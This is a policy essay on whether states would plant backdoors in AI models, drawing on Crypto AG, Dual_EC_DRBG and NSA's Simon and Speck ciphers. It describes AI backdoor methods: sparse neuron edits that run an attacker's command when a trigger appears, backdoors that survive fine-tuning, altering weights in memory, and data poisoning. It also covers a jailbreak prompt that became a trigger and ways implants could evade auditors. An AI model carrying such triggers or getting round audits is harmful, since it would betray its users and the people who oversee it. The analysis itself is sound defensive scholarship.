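A state that forces a company to plant a backdoor risks exposure, because every engineer who carries out the order could reveal it. At Crypto AG, most employees did not know who owned the company. In 1977 the company fired an engineer who had fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages.

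A state would need a spy or an intruder to get into a rival's model. Chinese groups already target AI research and models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, and one has tried since at least April 2025 to steal passwords from AI policy specialists in the United States. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were inside both companies, in an interview reported by NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He knows how the companies vet staff, but this is his opinion, and he offered no evidence that outsiders could check. He was also talking about theft, which only requires copying the weights, whereas planting a backdoor requires changing the weights or the training data without being detected.

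In November 2026 Microsoft researchers described Lazarus, a technique that hides a backdoor in a model by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining. Their altered agent behaved normally until a trigger appeared, such as a change of date, and then ran an attacker's command. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) notes that a compromised account or storage system could give an attacker the necessary access to the weights. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in an attack.

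An intruder could also change a model while it is running. The American security company Eclypsium altered weights in a server's memory and greatly increased the probability that a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports Eclypsium's view that China, Russia or the United States could do this to a chosen user. The attacker first needs access to the data centre's network, and certain protections have to be off. Nvidia, whose equipment Eclypsium used, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them.

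The United States may have a less obvious way to tamper with Chinese models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. If they are right, an American developer could hide a preference in the answers it sends to accounts it suspects of distillation. Phantom Transfer needs a large share of the training text to be poisoned, and heavy distillation could supply that. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this.

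### What an implant adds to cheaper methods

The weakest part of the case that a state would plant a backdoor is the assumption that it needs one. If foreigners use a chatbot hosted in its territory, the state can order the company to hand over what they type. This requires no change to the model, and it is much of what DHS fears from DeepSeek.

Ordinary hacking also gives states a great deal of access already. *Infosecurity Magazine* describes Chinese groups that seek long-term, hidden access to government and infrastructure networks in the United States, Japan and Taiwan. Many experts believe that some of this access is meant for disrupting services in a war, and a dormant backdoor would serve the same purpose. AI models are making hacking easier. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that CrowdStrike found hackers had used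 DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

States also have accidental flaws to exploit. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report newly found vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret. In Hirundo's tests of Qwen3-Coder, most of the programs for both defence contractors were vulnerable to ready-made attacks, so a state might gain little by making such code slightly worse.

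Banerjee and Aarne use similar reasoning to conclude that criminals are unlikely attackers, since ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. They do not apply it to states, which they rank as the most likely attackers. One reason to treat states differently is that they may not want to use up their limited supply of flaws unknown to defenders on minor targets, whereas a single implant could keep creating new flaws in many places.

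An implant could also do things that spying cannot, such as influencing a decision by making a model leave evidence out of a briefing, even on a computer with no internet connection. And if one coding model writes software for thousands of organisations, an attacker could tamper with that model instead of breaking into each organisation.

This last advantage is smaller than it looks. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives corrupting a coding agent to add vulnerabilities to American software. In his own essay, Banerjee doubts this would go unnoticed, because the backdoor would activate in every American codebase. A backdoor with an obscure trigger phrase would be harder to notice but would affect only code that contains the phrase. He suggests that operatives could insert the phrase into codebases they have already penetrated. But operatives with that access can read the code and perhaps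 change it, so the backdoor would mainly add deniability and a way back in if they lose their original access.

Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the American company Exabeam, said of the Lazarus research that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence", according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He still thought it warranted preparation. In 2007, Schneier was puzzled about why the NSA would want Dual_EC_DRBG, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on arguments that a state would not bother to plant a backdoor.

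### Surviving retraining and reaching the target

A cipher can stay in use for decades, but developers replace AI models often, and customers adapt them. A state that plants a backdoor in a model has to design it to survive changes that others will make.

The BadBone attack on image models shows that this is possible under favourable conditions. The backdoor did nothing until a customer adapted the model with prompt learning, a method that needs little computing power, and then responded only to a trigger. The trigger fooled the adapted models about 99 percent of the time. However, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026), the attacker had to foresee how the customer would use the model. When the attacker's data differed too much from the customer's, one adapted model became almost useless at its real job, which would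 have alerted the customer.

A backdoor added late in development avoids most retraining. The Lazarus edit can be made to a finished model, and Eclypsium's attack changes a copy that is already in use, but the attacker must repeat either one for each new version. A backdoor planted through pre-training data could affect every version that developers build from the same base model, but Banerjee notes that they have several opportunities to remove it during post-training, even if they don't know it is there.

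In their report, Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning of pre-training data "spray and pray" because its results are so uncertain, yet they rank states first among possible attackers. These judgments are compatible because the ranking only compares states with insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems, and does not give the probability that any of them will act. A state is also the attacker best able to avoid this uncertainty, by recruiting someone inside the company.

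A state that exports a backdoored model would also have difficulty targeting only its rivals, because a published model reaches the state's own citizens too. A trigger would have to distinguish between them using clues such as language, company names or the task. Crypto AG could send weak machines to one government and strong ones to another. A company that hosts its model can similarly serve different versions to different customers, but everyone who downloads a single published file gets the same model.

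### Russian websites in chatbot answers

Russia has no model as widely used abroad, so it would have to work through other countries' models. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, roughly 150 websites that have published millions of pro-Kremlin articles. The sites seem designed more for the programs that collect web pages for AI developers than for human readers. The French government agency Viginum traced an earlier set of these sites to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

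In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Banerjee points out that NewsGuard did not release its prompts, so nobody could repeat the test. He cites a preliminary study in which only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation, and references to Pravda sites appeared almost exclusively when the question was narrow and reliable sources were scarce.

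The researchers attribute this to "data voids", subjects with so little credible material that a search returns whatever is available. The difference between 5 percent and a third may come largely from the choice of questions, because a test built around obscure false claims will show more repetition than one that also covers well-reported subjects.

Even the higher figure would not be evidence of a backdoor. When a chatbot searches the web and quotes a Pravda article, its weights have not changed, and the user can often see the source. The articles are public and give nobody access that others lack. It would be data poisoning, and could count as an implant, if the network's text had entered training data and changed how a model answers. Banerjee found no good evidence that this has happened, or that any attack on pre-training data has given a model a meaningful political bias.

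Banerjee thinks public text has produced a working trigger. By his account, Pliny the Liberator's jailbreak prompts were so common on X that Grok 4 learned to drop its safety rules in response to a short prompt. As far as Banerjee knows, Pliny did not intend this, so it was not a backdoor. But it suggests that a state could get a simple trigger into a commercial model by publishing enough text, even if changing the model's politics is much harder.

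### The price of exposure

Banerjee and Aarne see the risk of attribution as the main restraint on states, because a state caught attacking American companies would face diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation. But intent is hard to prove, which weakens that restraint. Cohere had Qwen's weights and written reasoning and still could not tell whether the model's upload was deliberate. A government accused of planting a well-disguised backdoor could blame messy training data and might be believed.

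Buyers, however, can react without proof of a backdoor. Willison quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote in 2025 that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models are Chinese. The DHS order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek. Suspicion alone can therefore do an exporter some of the harm that discovery of a backdoor would.

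If China's developers have already lost their most cautious foreign customers, proof of an implant would harm them less than before, which weakens deterrence. Beijing would also gain less from an implant, because those customers are the ones an intelligence agency would most like to reach. But Chinese models still have many other users. They accounted for 41 percent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*.

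Recent Chinese policy does not look like a plan to spread implants as widely as possible. Ding and Anderson report that the commerce ministry has proposed limits on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, and that "world-leading" language models could also face restrictions abroad. Alibaba released its newest flagship model without the weights. An agency that relied on open-weight exports to carry its backdoors would probably have wanted more open releases. But publishing fewer weights would bring more foreign users to Chinese servers, where the state could watch them without a backdoor.

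American companies have far more foreign revenue at stake in the most advanced models, so the United States could lose more if an American implant were exposed. But not all of Crypto AG's customers left when they had reason to. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying. Several countries then suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying, according to the CIA history described by the *Washington Post*.

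### An illustrative decision model

A simple calculation illustrates how these considerations combine, though nobody has reliable values for it. Let B be the yearly benefit of an implant, h the yearly chance of exposure, and L the loss from exposure. If h is constant, exposure takes 1/h years on average, so the planter can expect a total benefit of B/h before losing L. Ignoring the resources needed to plant the implant, it is worthwhile when B/h > L, or equivalently, B > hL.

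NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006, and the press exposed it in 2013. If seven years were the average time to exposure, h would be one in seven, or about 14 percent, and planting a backdoor would be worthwhile only if L were less than seven years' benefit. The table shows the same calculation for two other cases, treating each as if it were typical.

| Case | Time until exposure | Planting pays if the loss is below |
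|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, from the first altered release | About 5 weeks | 5 weeks' benefit |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, from NIST's approval | 7 years | 7 years' benefit |
| Crypto AG, from the secret purchase | 50 years | 50 years' benefit |

The range is too wide to support a forecast. The sample also includes only backdoors that somebody exposed, so the true average could be longer.

The formula doesn't fully fit AI models, because the benefit ends when users move to a newer model, but anyone can still examine the old model's open weights as tools improve. Suppose a model stays in use for two years and the yearly chance of exposure remains one in seven for as long as the file exists. The planter can then expect about 1.7 years' benefit, because exposure sometimes comes early, and will still suffer the loss eventually. The limit on L therefore falls from seven years' benefit to 1.7. A government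 that cares little about distant losses would accept a larger loss, as would one whose implant passed into later models.

| Change | Yearly benefit (B) | Yearly chance of exposure (h) | Loss on exposure (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Rises sharply | Rises once the state uses the implant | Falls, since trade and diplomacy have already broken down |
| Better automated auditing | Falls if defenders can also disable what they find | Rises | Rises if audits produce proof of intent |
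| A rival's growing dependence on the model | Rises | Rises, as more people use and test it | Rises with the exports at stake, unless customers cannot easily leave |

A state might install an implant in peacetime and save it for a war. If the yearly chance of war is 2 percent and the implant would then be worth 100 units, its expected benefit is 2 units a year. An unused implant leaves little evidence. If the yearly chance of exposure is 5 percent, planting it is worthwhile as long as L, the loss from exposure, is below 40 units. If the chance of exposure were 20 percent, the limit would be 10 units.

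Automated auditing could cause that kind of increase. Microsoft's scanner can check open-weight models at scale, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot Lazarus's altered neurons when asked to look. Reliable detection required comparing the model with its original weights, because the implant made large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes many small ones. Kirkwood objects that the announcement gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs, and that an attacker could design an implant to evade the auditor.

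Comparing a suspect model with a clean version works best against an intruder who alters a finished model, because a clean original exists. A developer that plants a backdoor while training its own model never has to publish a clean version. Automated auditing should therefore do more to deter tampering with a rival's model than planting a backdoor in one's own.

The risk that outsiders will discover a backdoor should also deter Chinese exporters more than American ones, as long as Chinese companies publish most of the widely used open weights and the leading American companies keep theirs private. A foreign government that depends on a closed American model has to trust the company's own checks or negotiate access for inspectors, so the United States would have less reason to fear discovery.

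## What the 2013 exposure did to trust in standards

By September 2013, NIST had approved a generator that nobody should use, Dual_EC_DRBG, and had given people reason to doubt its other standards. The first problem was easier to solve, because NIST had approved three other generators alongside Dual_EC_DRBG.

### The withdrawal and the outside review

Within days of the first press reports, NIST issued a bulletin that strongly recommended against using Dual_EC_DRBG. On 21 April 2014 it published a draft revision of the standard that removed the generator. NIST (2014) told vendors to switch to one of the standard's three other generators without waiting for the final text, and told buyers to ask whether their products relied on Dual_EC_DRBG. It attributed the removal to its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm", and did not accuse NSA of anything. The final revision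 came out in June 2015, according to the research website *Dual EC DRBG*, so the generator stayed in the published standard for 21 months after the warning.

NIST also had to examine how it wrote standards. It published draft rules in February 2014 and asked its main advisory committee to review them. The committee convened outside experts, including Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption. Rivest wanted NIST to rely much less on NSA, and to put every communication between the two agencies about standards in writing and on the public record. The reviewers accepted that NIST could consult NSA, but wanted NIST to be able to assess and reject NSA's advice.

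Some public comments on the draft rules were harsher. Lange complained in *Comments on NISTIR 7977* that the text praised NSA's work instead of promising change. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked NIST to document why it chose each critical parameter, and asked whether it trained its staff to spot attempts to subvert a standard. The Internet Architecture Board, which helps oversee the internet's technical standards, wanted improvements to cover not only FIPS but also Special Publications, the series that had included Dual_EC_DRBG (Housley, 2014).

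### What the new rules say about NSA

NIST's final rules, NISTIR 7977, appeared in March 2016 and keep NSA involved. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires NIST to consult several agencies, including NSA, to avoid duplicated work and keep its standards compatible with those for national security systems (NIST, 2016). Technical staff from NIST and NSA also meet every month.

The main change is disclosure. NIST promises to publicly acknowledge any contribution that significantly affects a standard. If another agency's employees designed an algorithm, NIST will name the agency, even where the law forbids naming the individuals. It also promises to treat other agencies' formal comments the same way as public comments, publish its reasons for every substantive change to a draft, and examine the design of proposed algorithms, including their constants.

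Under these rules, NIST would have had to name NSA as the designer of Dual_EC_DRBG and examine the origin of P and Q. But the rules fall short of what Rivest wanted. Kostyuk and Landau write that NIST now accepts submissions only in writing, yet the rules also mention information that NSA provides at the monthly meetings. If secret information affects a standard, NIST promises only to make every effort to publish a meaningful summary. The public still has to trust NIST's judgement, and NIST calls formal processes "necessary but insufficient".

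NIST is now better able to question what NSA tells it. It had four cryptographers when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, and more than three times as many by 2019. It also hosts five or six guest researchers in cryptography each year, some sponsored by foreign governments.

### Why cryptographers came back

Kostyuk and Landau argue that NIST remained the world's main source of cryptographic standards. Their strongest evidence is the response to NIST's search for post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most internet connections used at the time. NIST held its first workshop on the subject in April 2015, less than two years after the exposure, and leading cryptographers from around the world attended. NIST later received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries.

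NIST had built up goodwill through the competitions for AES and later SHA-3, a hash function that produces a short fingerprint of a file. Researchers also had a practical reason to return. A senior cryptographer told Kostyuk and Landau that people all over the world would use an algorithm if NIST chose it.

No other organisation could easily replace NIST. Few foreign governments would trust a Chinese or Russian agency with the job. Europe had excellent cryptographers, but its governments treated cryptography as a national security matter, which EU treaties leave to member states. Several senior European cryptographers said Germany, France and Britain had opposed a common European effort. Japan's programme had little influence abroad. Companies had the money, but their rivals doubted they would judge algorithms fairly.

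This evidence shows continued reliance on NIST more clearly than renewed trust in it. A researcher who distrusts NIST still has reason to submit an algorithm and to look for faults in competing ones. Kostyuk and Landau acknowledge that some participants did not consider NIST trustworthy. Most of their interviews were with people who had worked with NIST, and Landau had served on a federal board that advised it.

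NIST did lose some influence. After 2013 a few cryptographers also questioned its ordinary elliptic curves, which NSA had generated in the 1990s. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes replied that nobody had found a weakness in them and that NSA's protective branch had produced them while pushing for strong encryption. The doubts still led standards groups to consider alternatives. Google adopted Bernstein's Curve25519 without consulting NIST, and it became the usual choice for agreeing on keys in web connections. The curve was also fast and had working code, so distrust was probably only part of the reason for its adoption.

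Kostyuk and Landau doubt that NIST's position will last, mainly for political reasons. They point to the growing fragmentation of the internet and to the first Trump administration's withdrawals from international agreements, which made European governments warier of American promises. Foreign users who distrust the US government could stop using NIST's standards even if the agency runs its competitions fairly.

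### NSA brings its ciphers to ISO

NSA had more difficulty with algorithms it proposed under its own name. In June 2013, the month of the first Snowden reports, it published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power, such as sensors and electronic tags.

NIST did not adopt NSA's ciphers Simon and Speck. In a 2015 talk, Kelsey said that NIST would encourage NSA to present such proposals to conferences and standards organisations. By then NSA had already taken them to ISO. Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* points out that ISO approval brings a commercial advantage. World Trade Organization agreements urge governments to base technical rules on international standards, so a country would find it harder to block products that used an ISO-approved cipher.

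ISO's experts met in private, and much of the public account comes from Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, who took part and opposed the proposal. When ISO asked for views in 2014 and 2015, only four countries responded. Russia and the United States supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway objected. ISO then made two of the NSA designers editors of the draft, so they handled other countries' objections to their own work.

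Reuters interviewed a dozen current and former delegates about the dispute over two NSA encryption algorithms for its 2017 article *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*. Many were suspicious because of the Snowden documents and because NSA officials sat in the American delegation. SC Magazine's *ISO decides not to approve two NSA encryption algorithms citing trust issues* lists Germany, Japan and Israel among the countries whose experts were involved. At a meeting in India in October 2015, some experts raised NSA's part in Dual_EC_DRBG. Ashur and Luykx recall that Debby Wallner, who led the American delegation, replied that NSA had apologised and it was time to move on. The official summary does not mention the exchange.

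### The argument over a safety margin

The experts mainly asked for a design rationale, in which designers explain their choices and describe the attacks they have tried. Most new ciphers come with one. NSA's representative first said that writing it was not the designers' job. NSA published a rationale in 2017, but it largely cited attacks that outsiders had already found.

The sharpest technical dispute was over the number of rounds. A cipher of this type repeats a simple scrambling step, called a round, many times. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds, and the security margin is the share of rounds that the best attack doesn't reach. NSA wrote that its ciphers' margins averaged about 30 percent and never fell below 25 percent.

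ISO's experts calculated lower security margins from NSA's own numbers. One version of Simon has 68 rounds. NSA estimated that a detectable statistical pattern could survive 37 of them, and that combining many such patterns might extend this by half in the worst case, to 55.5. An attacker can usually get through one more round at each end, for a total of 57.5. That leaves a margin of 10.5 rounds, or about 15 percent of the 68.

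NSA replied that the extra half had been a very conservative upper limit, and changed it to a quarter. With that figure, the attack reaches about 48 rounds and the margin rises to 29 percent. The cipher had not changed, so the higher margin depended on an estimate that outsiders could not fully check, because NSA kept its internal analysis secret.

In October 2017 the experts asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of every attack that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The NSA editors would not answer, which left the experts without the assurance they wanted. The refusal is only weak evidence of a flaw, because an intelligence agency has reason to hide what it knows about codebreaking even when a cipher is sound.

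### How the votes went

ISO works by consensus, which means no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. In doubtful cases, a two-thirds majority may be enough. The table shows the three ballots of national standards bodies. The percentages exclude abstentions.

| Meeting that discussed the result | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017, New Zealand | 15 | 8 | 65% |
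| October 2017, Germany | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| April 2018, China | 14 | 8 | 64% |

Any of these results would have crossed the two-thirds threshold if a single country had switched sides. In the first ballot, 26 countries abstained. The second ballot passed the threshold, but opponents still had substantial objections, and ISO prepared another draft instead of approving the ciphers.

As concessions, NSA first removed the versions with the smallest blocks, and in 2017 dropped every version with blocks shorter than 128 bits. Several outlets then reported that ISO had rejected the ciphers, and *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (Schneier, 2017) repeated the news, but the strongest versions were still under consideration. ISO's experts ended the project in April 2018, when eight of the sixteen countries at the meeting voted to cancel it, four voted to continue and four abstained.

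The experts officially explained that Simon and Speck did not have the necessary level of confidence, but said this was not a judgement on the ciphers' security. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that they contained backdoors. A backdoor that only NSA could use would be hard to build into such a simple design. Anyone could encrypt with the cipher, but only NSA could decrypt without the user's key, which would in effect make it a public-key system. Such systems normally need much more complex mathematics than the few basic operations in Simon and Speck. NSA could more plausibly have known a secret attack, but nobody has shown that it did.

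*How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (Ashur and Luykx, 2018) claims too much in its title. The exposure contributed to the outcome, since delegates cited it in emails and comments. But the missing rationale and thin security margins were reasonable objections to a cipher from any designer, and ISO had already standardised two others for small devices, PRESENT and CLEFIA.

The rejection was also incomplete. In November 2018, a different ISO subcommittee published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency identification tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024. NIST held an open competition for cryptography suited to small devices and in 2023 chose Ascon, a design by European researchers.

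### Suspicion in the post-quantum competition

Bernstein had criticised NIST since at least 2014, when he objected to how quickly it issued standards and suspected that NSA still had a private channel to it. Kostyuk and Landau describe him as largely an outlier. In 2022 he sued NIST under the Freedom of Information Act for records of its dealings with NSA over the post-quantum project.

In July 2022 NIST chose Kyber as its main post-quantum method for agreeing on keys. The following year Bernstein argued that NIST had overestimated the security of Kyber-512, the smallest version, by multiplying two figures for the work an attack requires when it should have added them. Such a mistake can greatly inflate the estimate; for example, multiplying 2^90 by 2^40 gives 2^130, while adding them gives about 2^90. Dustin Moody, who led the project at NIST, replied that experts could reasonably disagree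 and that NIST did not accept Bernstein's conclusion.

The disagreement is about how to account for the use of a computer's memory, which is difficult even for specialists. It is not evidence of a backdoor in Kyber, and nobody has published any. Most of Kyber's designers worked in Europe, and NSA has chosen the largest version to protect classified American systems. Bernstein also had a stake in the outcome, because NIST passed over his team's rival design, NTRU Prime, though it selected another scheme he had helped to design. The practical risk is limited because web browsers generally combine the middle version, Kyber-768, with Curve25519, and an attacker has to break both.

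In 2025 Bernstein opposed a proposal to let TLS connections use the new method alone, and accused NSA of pushing for weaker protection. Supporters replied that a single method was simpler and that some customers, including those bound by NSA's rules, wanted it. Bernstein's technical case for keeping two methods does not depend on his suspicion of NSA. SIKE, another candidate in NIST's project, had survived years of study before researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core.

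### China's separate programme

In February 2025 China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals from around the world for a new generation of algorithms, including post-quantum ones. The Snowden documents gave China an obvious reason not to rely on American standards, but its separate approach to cryptography began long before 2013. Regulations issued in 1999 placed commercial cryptography under state control. In 2003 China tried to make its own wireless-security standard, which used a then-secret cipher, compulsory, but it backed down the next year after American objections. It published its own standard for elliptic-curve encryption in 2010.

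China would therefore probably have wanted its own post-quantum standards even without the exposure. Governments may also run separate programmes for reasons other than distrust, such as supporting domestic researchers or keeping control of their own systems. South Korea, an American ally, ran its own post-quantum competition and announced the winners in January 2025. The leading designs in an earlier Chinese contest, which ended in 2020, relied on the same general type of mathematics as Kyber, so the standards diverged more than the underlying science.

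The effect of the 2013 exposure is easier to see among American allies. Germany had mostly relied on American standards but was one of the first countries to object to the NSA's ciphers Simon and Speck, while Russia supported them. The exposure seems to have made allies more suspicious of the NSA without leading them to abandon NIST.

### What made recovery possible

NIST's recovery depended on the problem being easy to isolate. Dual_EC_DRBG was a single, self-contained algorithm with approved substitutes, and many vendors only had to change a setting to replace it. Replacement still wasn't automatic, and Juniper kept the generator until 2016. If the suspect component had been AES, the repair would have taken far longer because banks, wireless networks and governments all use it.

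Critics could also check the substitutes without relying on NIST, because the algorithms and the attacks on them were public and researchers in any country could test them. Cryptographers who distrusted NIST could still take part in its competitions because their own analysis and their rivals' gave them some protection. NSA withheld part of its analysis of Simon and Speck, and critics distrusted those ciphers.

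Finally, people blamed NIST less than NSA. NIST was involved, but it had a separate mission and a record of fair competitions, and it could promise to depend less on NSA. Steve Lipner, a security specialist and longtime government adviser who was one of the outside reviewers, described the affair as something "that happened" to NIST. NSA could not describe its own role that way. Five years after the exposure, it could not get enough countries to approve two ciphers, even though nobody had found a backdoor in them.

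## What an exposed implant would do to cooperation on AI safety

No state implant in a major AI model has been confirmed, so predictions about what would happen if one were exposed rest on inference and older cases. But accusations alone have already changed which products companies use and what governments say about each other.

### The Claude Code dispute

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sends each request to the Claude model along with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but many developers there use them anyway, for instance by routing their requests through a proxy server outside the country.

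A Reddit user, LegitMichel777, discovered that Claude Code was secretly marking some users' requests, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. From version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, if a user had an active proxy, Claude Code compared the computer's time zone with two Chinese ones and searched the proxy's address for Chinese domains and AI laboratories. It then encoded the result in the system prompt's date line by changing the date format and swapping an apostrophe for a near-identical character. Users could not see the difference, but Anthropic could read it. Anthropic had also disguised the code and left the check out of the release notes.

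The researcher Thereallo (2026) analysed the same code and called it a weird choice but "not a malicious feature". On Thereallo's computer, which sent requests straight to Anthropic, the program would have produced an ordinary date and apostrophe.

Thariq Shihipar, the team member who defended the feature as an experiment, said Anthropic had launched it in March to counter unauthorised resellers and distillation. He said the team had since built stronger protections and would remove the code in the next day's release. On 24 June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

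On 3 July an Alibaba insider confirmed that the company would ban employees from using Anthropic's tools starting 10 July, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026). The stated reason was the risk of backdoors. Alibaba told staff to use Qoder, its own programming tool, instead.

China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, followed on 8 July with a warning of "security backdoor risks, posing a severe threat", according to AFP's *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). The warning concerned users' location and identity information and covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. It advised users to uninstall these versions or update, so the database apparently did not consider the rest of the program compromised. Anthropic rejected the word "backdoor" and called the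 mechanism an anti-abuse measure.

The feature clearly meets two of the three conditions for a backdoor, because Anthropic added it on purpose and users did not know about it. It meets the third only weakly, because Anthropic learned something about a user's location and connection but gained no way into the user's computer. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) notes that no public independent audit has shown that the code allowed remote control or stole source code. "Covert tracking" is a better description than "backdoor". The feature was not an implant either, as far as anyone knows, because no public evidence shows that Anthropic added it for a government.

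Global Times asked why Anthropic had not told users about the check if it only wanted to prevent abuse. Anthropic had a reason for secrecy, since resellers who knew about the check could avoid it, but LegitMichel777 thought skilled attackers could easily avoid it anyway. Anthropic could have announced that it checked for prohibited access without explaining how, which would have answered much of the criticism.

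It is unclear how much of Alibaba's reaction was about security, because the ban came nine days after Anthropic's accusation and helped Alibaba's own product.

### Nvidia's H20 chip

China had made an accusation with less evidence a year earlier. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

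Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and argued that building in such features would help hackers. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

The regulator was right about the lawmakers, since the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required exporters to equip advanced chips with a way of verifying their location. But a proposed law doesn't show that chips already on sale have such a feature. A feature that the law openly required and buyers knew about would resemble Clipper and would not be a backdoor.

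Nvidia could not easily prove its denial, because a chip has billions of components and outsiders cannot inspect them all. China also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips because China was trying to build its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The backdoor allegation may have contributed to this shift, but China had wanted its own chips long before the allegation.

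### Refusing shared tools and joint tests

Rivals who wanted to check each other's AI systems would need shared tools, such as a test suite that both sides run or monitoring software in data centres. A country that had found an implant in a rival's model would have reason to suspect the rival's tools as well.

UN weapons inspectors in Iraq faced this problem in the 1990s. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the inspectors' remote monitoring system and used it to listen to the Iraqi military, without the knowledge of their agency, UNSCOM. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying and had stopped cooperating in 1998, so the report did not cause the breakdown, but the report did support Iraq's main complaint. In December 1999 the UN replaced UNSCOM with a new agency that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing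 them from governments. Its inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

AI testers can avoid some of this suspicion by publishing their tools. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, publishes the code of Inspect, its software for running tests, so a suspicious government can read it and build its own copy. Publication helps less when the tool uses a language model to conduct an audit or judge the answers, as Petri does, because that model could contain an implant that makes it overlook certain faults. This is an inference, and nobody has reported such a case.

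A state could also refuse to submit its models for joint testing. Developers already have a reason to keep models away from rivals, because a tester can save the answers and use them to train a competing model, which is called distillation. Anthropic bars organisations majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (translated by Georgetown University), China's Ministry of Commerce rejects American accusations of distillation and claims that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

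An exposed implant would give developers another reason to refuse testing, because a tester who found a trigger might keep it for their own government's use instead of reporting it. The state that planted the implant would also want to withhold any other models that contained it. An honest developer and a guilty one could therefore give the same reason for refusing a test.

### Reading warnings as probes

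In 2021 two researchers at the University of Minnesota published a paper on sneaking flaws into Linux. They had sent its maintainers a few deliberately faulty corrections under false names to see whether reviewers would notice. That April another member of the group sent corrections that he said came from a new bug-finding tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took them for another experiment, banned contributions from the whole university, and began removing its earlier ones. A later review of 435 contributions found that most were sound.

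Governments would probably react in a similar way. To warn another country about a flaw in its AI model, a government has to reveal that its own experts have been attacking the model. After an implant had been exposed, the recipient might wonder whether the warning was meant to test its defences, or whether the proposed repair contained a worse flaw.

Sending a warning can also harm the sender. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, to the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese media reported that the industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the division had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. If a Chinese laboratory found a dangerous flaw in an American model, it would have to consider its government's reaction before sharing the finding.

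Such suspicion can extend to safety proposals in general. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that China naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to four people who attended. An exposed American implant would give Chinese officials evidence for the view that such proposals are a trap.

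### Mistaking accidents for attacks, and attacks for accidents

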